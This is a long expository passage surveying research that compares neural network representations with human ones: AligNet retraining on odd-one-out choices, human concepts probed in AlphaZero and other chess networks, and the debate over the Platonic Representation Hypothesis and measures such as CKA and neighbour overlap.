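Before the change, the top two pairs are swapped in the model's ranking, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. After the change, the order matches and ρ is 1. A real study needs far more than three pairs, and 1,854 pictures give about 1.7 million.

The result depends on which layer of the network researchers examine. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared networks with people layer by layer. The last layer always matched people best in convolutional networks, an older design, while the middle layers matched best in vision transformers trained on pictures paired with text. Researchers also use correlations like these to compare one model with another.

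### Retraining models on human choices

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) uses the odd-one-out test both to measure how image models differ from people and to change the models. Its method, AligNet, starts from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about pictures of 1,854 objects. Lampinen and Greff, two members of the team, explain that a large model retrained directly on so few pictures would soon overfit to them and lose many of its earlier skills.

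The researchers therefore first made a teacher model. They took SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match pictures with text, and left its weights as they were. They only added a simple adjustment to the list of numbers it produces for each picture:

x′ = Wx + b

Here W is a table of weights that can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers, and b shifts them. The fox's change from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5) was an adjustment of this kind, with b equal to zero.

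People often disagree about a triplet, and the researchers wanted the teacher to reflect this. They used a statistical model of the THINGS choices to estimate the share of people, p, who would make each of the three choices. Then they looked for the W and b that brought the teacher's probabilities, q, as close as possible to these shares, as measured by

Σ p log(p/q)

This sum is zero when the two match exactly. Suppose that 80% of people would pick the starfish, 10% the fox and 10% the cat. For the invented model, the sum is 1.5 before the change and 0.2 after it (with natural logarithms). It is still above zero because the model now gives the starfish 96%, which is too confident. The formula also penalised large distortions, so that the teacher would keep the fine distinctions it already made. The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing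 gives 33.3%, and people disagree among themselves so often that the practical maximum is about 66.7%.

In the second step, the teacher simulated human choices for pictures that no participant had judged. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters of pictures that the teacher treated as similar. For each of 10 million triplets, they drew two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, then recorded the teacher's probabilities.

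In the third step, they retrained other image models, the students, to match the teacher's probabilities. Some students were ordinary classifiers, while others had learned to write captions or learned from unlabelled pictures. This time all the weights could change, although the training penalised moving them far from their original values.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Some triplets showed three broadly different things, some showed three of the same kind, and some showed two of one kind and one of another. The table gives the range across the student models:

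| Triplet | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three of the same kind | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The student models can score higher than people because the right answer in this test is the majority's choice. One person may have unusual opinions, but a model trained on thousands of people's choices learns what most people would pick.

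The models improved most on triplets of broadly different things, where one model had hardly done better than guessing. Before retraining, an ordinary classifier represented lizards much like some plants and fruits that shared their colour or texture, but afterwards it represented lizards more like other animals. The models also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. For broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to around 0.5.

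Retraining also made the models more reliable on tasks unrelated to the odd-one-out test. All the models improved on tests where the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, such as learning "dog" from some breeds and recognising others. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. When the models had to learn each category from a single picture, they did better in 32 of 40 cases. So at least for pictures, grouping things more as people do can help models with tasks that were not designed to measure agreement with people.

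DINOv1, which had learned from unlabelled pictures, matched people's choices on 62.9% of the triplets of the same kind both before and after retraining. The best ordinary classifier already told kinds apart so well that it had little room to improve. The robustness tests used natural photographs, so we can't tell from the gains whether AligNet protects against the invisible alterations that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that their models don't account for the context in which people judge similarity, and that people differ between cultures and make mistakes that models shouldn't copy.

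### Different reasons for the same choice

Two people may both pick the starfish as the odd one out, one because it isn't a mammal and the other because of its shape. We can distinguish their reasons only by looking at many choices together. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) does this for people and for VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier from 2014.

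They used the human choices from THINGS and simulated 20 million choices for VGG-16, based on its activity for 24,102 pictures of the same objects. They then looked for a short list of properties that would predict the human choices, and another that would predict the network's. Each object gets a score for every property, and two objects are similar if they score highly on the same ones. The method sets most scores to zero and allows none to be negative, which makes the properties easier to interpret. It found 68 properties, or dimensions, for people and 70 for the network.

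Two raters sorted the dimensions without knowing which came from humans and which from the network. They classed each as visual, such as "round" or "green", about meaning, such as "food" or "technology", or a mixture. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while the network had far more visual and mixed ones. Other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. The raters agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a separate analysis using a language model's representations of the labels gave a similar result.

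Representational similarity analysis gave a moderate correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16, but individual dimensions showed clear mismatches. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, since pictures of animals scored highly on it. But some animals that scored highly on the matching human dimension scored very low on the network's, and cages and wire mesh scored highly only on the network's. Similarly, a dimension for string-like things included objects that were not like string.

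Before comparing the network directly with people, Mahner and colleagues checked its dimensions with several standard tools. They highlighted the parts of a picture that affected a dimension, generated pictures that scored as high as possible on it, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results generally fitted the labels that people had given the dimensions, and only the direct comparison revealed the differences. Naming a feature after the examples that activate it most, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders, can mislead in the same way. The top examples may all be animals even though the feature doesn't stand for "animal".

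The researchers also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In many triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Human choices depended mostly on meaning, while the network's depended more on visual and mixed dimensions. Mahner and colleagues caution that the odd-one-out test measures a more considered judgment, and that our visual system might also rely on visual properties to recognise an object at a glance.

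### Should AI reason as people do?

AligNet changes how models group pictures. A more ambitious proposal is to make AI systems reason through a decision as a person would. In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that many people want this for important decisions, and that researchers should develop methods to provide it. In one of their examples, a doctor has to let an AI system decide which patient gets a donated kidney. They say the system should decide as the doctor would "whilst calm and rested", and should give its actual reasons.

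They describe two ways present systems fall short. Language models can explain their decisions, but nobody can be sure the explanations are true, as with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. Simpler models can be fully transparent and still reason in an unfamiliar way. Researchers often model people's moral choices as a weighted sum, which adds or subtracts points for different facts about a patient. In interviews, many people instead described rules with thresholds. Someone might refuse to consider any patient above a certain level of risk, whereas in a weighted sum enough points elsewhere could always make up for the risk. The two methods may agree on most patients but disagree on an unusual one.

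Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans whether they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer an AI system that reasons like a thoughtful person over one that is equally accurate but reasons in a foreign way or can't explain itself. About 87% could, though they only had to imagine one such situation. A clear majority preferred human-like reasoning in only 5 of 16 specific areas, including moral advice, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Weather forecasting was among the areas where people were least likely to have a preference. The wording may also have favored human-like reasoning, since the survey described one system as mirroring "a thoughtful, informed person" and another as possibly feeling "foreign".

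Critics doubt that AI systems need human-like reasoning. Keswani and colleagues quote Korteling and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that trust in AI should depend mainly on how well it performs. On this view, a system only has to reach the right decisions, no matter how it reaches them. This view is less convincing for kidney transplants than for addition modulo 113, because the next patient may be unlike any in the tests. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy matters a great deal and that many systems can do without human-like reasoning, but they reply that some people will not hand over important decisions to a system that reasons differently from them, however accurate it is. In studies they cite, both ordinary participants and military medical experts were more willing to delegate to an AI system if they thought it made medical decisions as they would.

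Others object that human-like reasoning will make systems less accurate. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues partly support this objection, because patterns invisible to people were enough on their own to classify most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a system limited to what people can see cannot use them. Ilyas and colleagues also describe simple mathematical cases in which a classifier must give up some accuracy to become robust, and others in which it can be perfectly accurate and robust. The AligNet results are evidence against the objection, since the retrained models usually became more accurate on new tasks. Keswani and colleagues argue that human-like reasoning need not be less accurate in principle, and that early attempts at it have not always reduced accuracy. Neither side can settle this in general, because the answer probably depends on whether people are good at the task.

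It is unclear whether anyone could build such a system. AligNet needed millions of choices from thousands of people, and a single doctor can't supply nearly that many. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, which should reduce the number of examples needed. They also don't think a system has to match its user in every respect. Military medics, for instance, were willing to leave decisions to colleagues who would accept somewhat more or less personal risk than they would, but often not to a colleague who favoured patients from his own group.

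Asking people for their reasons can also mislead, because people do not always know how they decide. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. A system that learned from her choices would favour elite universities too, while one that followed her stated reasons would pick candidates she tends to reject. Keswani and colleagues would show her the conflict and let her decide whether to correct the system or her own choices, but they admit there is little evidence yet on how best to do this.

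## Chess networks and human chess concepts

The image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted, so they could have learned human categories from the sorting. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained without any human games. It started with random weights and the rules of chess, played against itself, and became better than any person. It could therefore acquire human chess concepts only if they helped it win.

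AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search plays out many possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selects and the results of the games.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

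In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to search the network for human concepts. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and material (the total value of each side's pieces). They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They also tried to read each concept from the raw board and from the untrained network, to see how much training had added.

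For many concepts, the probes did badly until about training step 32,000 of a million, and then improved quickly. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off or fell. One exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, where accuracy kept rising through the last block.

To find out which concepts matter to the network's own judgment, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its estimate of the result, v, from a weighted sum of concepts:

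v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Each c is the value of one concept, each w is its weight, and tanh maps the sum to between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Material and space gained weight first, after about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had little weight until about 32,000 steps. When the researchers used only the difference in the number of each piece, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results, and he also thought it had learned piece values before king safety.

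Late in training, however, Stockfish's scores for material and threats became harder to read from the network. AlphaZero may still have had the ideas behind them. Researchers examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, and in all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search will find the capture, but AlphaZero's network probably has to look a little way ahead itself. If so, the probe disagreed with Stockfish because the network already counted the queen as lost, as a good player would.

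These probes show only that the information is present in the network, and they cover only concepts that someone had written a formula for. An automatic method also found patterns in the network's later layers, but McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of these patterns.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They started from AlphaZero's choices. When its search prefers one line of play to another, the chosen line may contain something that the rejected one lacks. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of the rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the chosen line the higher score at every step:

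v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Suppose a layer has three neurons. Their activity is (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 5, 2) and then (1, 6, 1) along the rejected line. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the chosen line scores of 2 and 3 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 1, so the first neuron may carry the concept behind the choice. Many other weights would fit so little data. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, and preferred weights that were mostly zero. If a plan's purpose was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality so that the chosen line scored lower. Other positions in which the same weights separate the chosen line from the rejected one then serve as examples of the concept.

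Many candidates represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained this student on some examples and tested it on others. They then compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

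The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of patterns from grandmasters' games, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter identifies ideas that are missing from grandmasters' games, though grandmasters may have thought of some of them.

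Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the study reports their scores anonymously. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

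| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The study lists a gain of 6 for the fourth grandmaster, but its fractions give a gain of 9.

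In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and only then moved it to the grandmaster's square. This apparently pointless detour drew a pawn move that weakened the protection of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth less, and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without that weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

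Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues say that combining them in such a position was new. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which ideas it applies to which positions. A chess player can learn a concept like this from examples, without needing a word for it.

Schut and colleagues stress that their study is small. It also has no human comparison group. The student network could be compared with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles, so some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less open to it. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to a network, so their success is weak evidence about the concepts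 that failed that test.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from studying a different system, a transformer with 270 million weights introduced in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions in 10 million games, and it plays at grandmaster level without search.

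Lomasov and colleagues probed four of a chess network's 18 layers for six concepts from chess strategy, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge). In layers 2 to 5, their best type of probe detected well-defined concepts with around 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, drift toward "alien representations".

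A fall in a probe's accuracy can mean that the concept is gone, or that it remains in a form the probe can't read. Researchers have confused the two before, in work on Othello, a board game where players place black and white discs and flip each other's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves. Linear probes could hardly identify which squares held black or white discs. More flexible probes could, with an error rate of only 1.7%, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), so the model seemed to store the board in some complicated way.

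The linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't identify black discs on both turns. With the new labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer on, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). When researchers edited the model's activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", its moves changed to suit the altered board.

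Something similar could have happened in the chess transformer, which reads a position as a sequence of 79 symbols. Two of the three types of probe used only the activity for the last symbol, which stands for the chosen move. The third type used the activity for the whole sequence, and it also became less accurate in deeper layers. But on standard chess it scored only 57–67%, while one of the simpler probes scored 71–82% using only part of the same activity. The third type must have missed information that was there, so its low scores in deep layers are weak evidence that the concepts had disappeared.

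The high scores in early layers are also hard to interpret. A probe applied to the symbol for the chosen move might detect "advancement of the a, b or c pawns" partly from the move itself. McGrath and colleagues could check for such shortcuts by probing the raw board and an untrained network, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither comparison. They also report no interventions, so their results don't show which concepts the model uses in any layer.

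Even if the concepts do disappear, that may simply be because the last layers have to produce a move, and a concept is no longer useful once it has affected that choice. McGrath and colleagues suggested something similar for AlphaZero, whose later blocks might be selecting moves or computing things outside the researchers' list of concepts.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, provides better evidence about deep layers. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke its network down into sparse features and compared some of them with rules about the board. A feature in the first layer matched "enemy knight" perfectly. Features close to the output matched less closely but were still recognisable, such as one for squares where the player's queen or rook could give check. The information that affected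 a move also became concentrated on the squares where the move starts and ends, which is where Leela's last step reads it. A probe applied to other squares would therefore detect concepts less well in later layers, even if the network were still using them.

Lin and colleagues tested some features by intervention. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate by capturing a pawn that no enemy rook defended. When they switched on the feature for "defended by an enemy rook" at the pawn's square, the probability Leela gave the winning move fell from 29% to 9%, as expected if the network uses the feature the way a player would. But even before this intervention, Leela gave another move a slightly higher probability. When they deleted the feature for one of White's pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91%. They think Leela was giving too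 much weight to that pawn's defence. A network can therefore have familiar concepts in its deep layers and still combine them in a way no competent player would.

Chess networks don't seem to have to give up human concepts to get stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design that added over 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish. The researchers found features in the network for forks and pins, which every club player knows, and for less familiar patterns. Some features in these networks still don't match any concept that anyone can name.

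### Shuffled starting positions

Lomasov and colleagues base a second argument on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. Memorised openings are little help in it, but the strategic ideas still apply. They collected 240 positions from strong players' games, 40 for each of the six concepts, and had experts label them. They trained probes on standard chess and tested them on these positions. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% with the best type of probe, and for control of the centre from 77% to 73%. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding.

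Across all six concepts and three types of probe, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6, less than the 10–20% that Lomasov and colleagues give in their summary. The probes were also trained only on standard chess, so the drop may come partly from the probes rather than the model. Training them on Chess960 instead often made them worse, which Lomasov and colleagues take as a sign that the model finds these positions harder. But 40 examples of a concept are very few for training a probe with 1,024 inputs.

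Chess960 tests more directly what a model has memorised. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own transformer of the same size on nearly the same data. In Chess960 games, 99.4% of its moves were legal, although nothing forced it to follow the rules. Its Lichess rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it dropped from third place in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. The researchers suggest that the results differ because human opponents also lose the help of familiar openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in either game. The model had therefore learned rules and some strategy that carry over to new positions, but part of its strength came from familiarity.

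### Winning as a check on unfamiliar ideas

In chess, people can test an unfamiliar idea. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice looks like a blunder, but anyone who doubts it can play the position out and see who wins. The grandmaster study depended on this, since it used AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system about which patient should get a kidney has no such test, because people disagree about what a good outcome is. A strange recommendation could be an insight or a mistake, or it could serve an aim that nobody intended. Chess offers little evidence about that last possibility, because AlphaZero was trained simply to win.

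Networks trained for the same goal can learn to play differently. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared how the resulting networks replied to the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening. Many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high.

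## Whether models agree with one another and with people

AlphaZero networks trained for the same goal came to prefer different replies to the same opening. Outside chess, separately trained systems may differ less. If the world contains kinds of things, such as dogs and trees, and any system that predicts the world well has to keep track of them, these systems should end up with similar representations, whether they learned from photographs or from text. People learn from the same world, so one might hope that they share these representations too.

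### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in design, training data and training goal. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network recovers something about the objects that cast them.

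Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a range of visual tasks represented these photographs in similar ways, while the weaker models differed more from one another.

Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models trained only on text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether pictures that an image model represented as similar had captions that a language model also represented as similar. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the image models. But agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect and unrelated models score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

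They give three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations that would have worked for the earlier tasks. Larger models can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to find the best one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions.

There is also a mathematical argument, for an idealised world. Suppose a system learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time or at unrelated moments. In the best solution, their similarity is, up to a constant,

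log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each one separately. For example, if rain and umbrellas each occur in 10% of moments and occur together in 5%, they coincide five times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The pictures of rain and umbrellas then coincide exactly as often as the words do, so a system trained on pictures and a system trained on words learn the same similarities.

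Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to show in a picture, and that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In line with this, more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the image models.

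*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the Platonic hypothesis unmotivated. One objection is that the underlying reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This is a problem for the comparison with Plato, but less of one for the weaker claim that different models come to encode the same statistics about the world.

### Two measures of agreement

Much of the later dispute is about how to measure agreement. Huh and colleagues mainly used the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each item i, take the k items closest to it in model A, the set N_A(i), and the k items closest to it in model B, the set N_B(i). The overlap is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all n items:

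(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the similarities at once. First, shift each model's lists of numbers so that they average zero. Then calculate the dot product of every pair of items, Kᵢⱼ in one model and Lᵢⱼ in the other. CKA is

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. This is the cosine of the two tables of similarities, and it is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other.

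Here are three invented models that each use a single number per word:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −11 | −1 | −14 |
| wolf | −9 | 1 | −6 |
| salmon | −1 | −11 | −4 |
| trout | 1 | −9 | 4 |
| oak | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| elm | 11 | 11 | 14 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in model B as in model A, so with k = 1 their overlap is 1. But the fish and the dogs have swapped places in B, and its CKA with A is only 0.26. Model C keeps all the words in the same order as A, and their CKA is 0.89. But the wolf's nearest neighbour in C is the salmon, and only the dog and the elm have the same nearest neighbour as in A, so the overlap is 0.33. The two measures rank B and C differently by similarity to A, so someone who used only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

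### How much agreement is due to model size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that large models can score higher on such measures simply because they are large. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers a model produces for each item. If the lists are long compared with the number of items, even unrelated models have a CKA well above zero. Neighbour overlap is hardly affected by width, because its chance level depends only on k and the number of items.

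The other cause is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 scores, and the highest will look good even if all of them are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the data. They match each picture with a random caption, which destroys any real relationship, and calculate the score again, including the choice of the best layers. After repeating this many times, they find a threshold, τ, that the shuffled data rarely exceed (normally about 5% of the time). If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

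(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model from the original study. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More able language models therefore matched the image models more closely on which items are neighbours, but the trend was much weaker for how far apart those neighbours are. They propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other. The Platonic version may still be partly right, since a correlation of 0.45 remains, and they present their hypothesis as a refinement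 of it.

### Agreement about categories and about details

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) examined a weakness of neighbour overlap, which is that it depends on the size of the collection. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same nearest neighbour for a car simply because there is only one other car. In a collection of millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours don't match even though both choices are sensible.

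Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of nearest neighbors compared for each item, at 10 and enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned pictures. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It fell far less between pairs of image models and pairs of language models. When k grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

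Koepke and colleagues tested whether the disagreement could arise because captions leave out much of what an image shows. When they used another AI model to help write longer captions, agreement stopped improving at around 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two image models. They also found that newer language models' agreement with image models no longer rises with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the upward trend partly continues on two older measures of language ability.

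*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the Aristotelian result mixes up two differences between the measures it compares. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. This measure counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the items into one network with the smallest total length.

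In the invented example, model A's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to salmon, salmon to trout, trout to oak and oak to elm. Model B's tree shares three of these five links. Among the real models, the share of links that models had in common grew with model size, even after calibration. You et al. conclude that agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

Next, they gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well its distances in the two models, d_A and d_B, match:

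exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / t)

A smaller t makes the comparison stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when t is 1, but 0.39 when t is 0.1. At t = 0.1, average agreement fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree, and at t = 0.01 it fell to about 6% for both. Models seem to converge much more on which things belong together than on how far apart they are. The lower scores alone are weak evidence for this, because a stricter measure has to give lower scores. The better evidence is that larger models also lost much of their advantage over smaller ones.

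### Does calibration remove real agreement?

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, questioned the calibration step that had removed most of the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest in those whose activity spreads over many independent directions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all pairs of layers, these layers largely determine the threshold, even though the real agreement may be in other layers.

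Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. After calibration, the small model scores 0.38 and the larger model scores 0.27. The larger model looks less aligned, perhaps only because one of its layers has a high chance level.

Something like this happened with LLaMA-1, a family of language models, where calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend also disappeared or shrank in two other families, but it survived in a fourth, Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, in the middle or at the end of each model, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. So the models may be converging globally after all.

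The evidence that larger models agree more is not strong either. LLaMA-1 and one other family had only three sizes each, so a trend in them could easily be chance. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In one family, a simpler way of scaling the activity reversed the trends in CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer, so that larger models appeared to agree less. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

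They also reexamined the other studies and found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees connect an item to its nearest neighbour, as all three shared links do in the invented example. The shared links therefore mostly repeat the neighbour-overlap result, and are weaker evidence of global agreement than they seem.

Shi and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in neighbour overlap in large collections at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together and comparing them tests finer distinctions. This fits Koepke and colleagues' view that the models disagree about details. In Shi and colleagues' test, overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. Overlap hardly fell between language models that differed only in their random starting weights, so a larger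 collection does not by itself make models disagree.

### Why models can agree without agreeing with people

Models in a group can agree closely with one another but less closely with outsiders. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of things in the same category, the models ranked the similarities almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Image models also agreed closely with one another, but agreement between the language models and the image models was clearly lower. People could be a third group that ranks the similarities differently from both.

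Image models agree with one another on patterns that people can't see and on odd-one-out choices that most people wouldn't make. A researcher who compared the models only with each other might assume that their shared answers were right.

Models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with how the world is divided up. Many learn from overlapping internet data, and their designs have to suit the same computer chips. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think and perform like people, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. If so, a system built for another purpose might not agree with people. Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks well. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins may find shortcuts that have nothing in common with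 those of a self-driving car.

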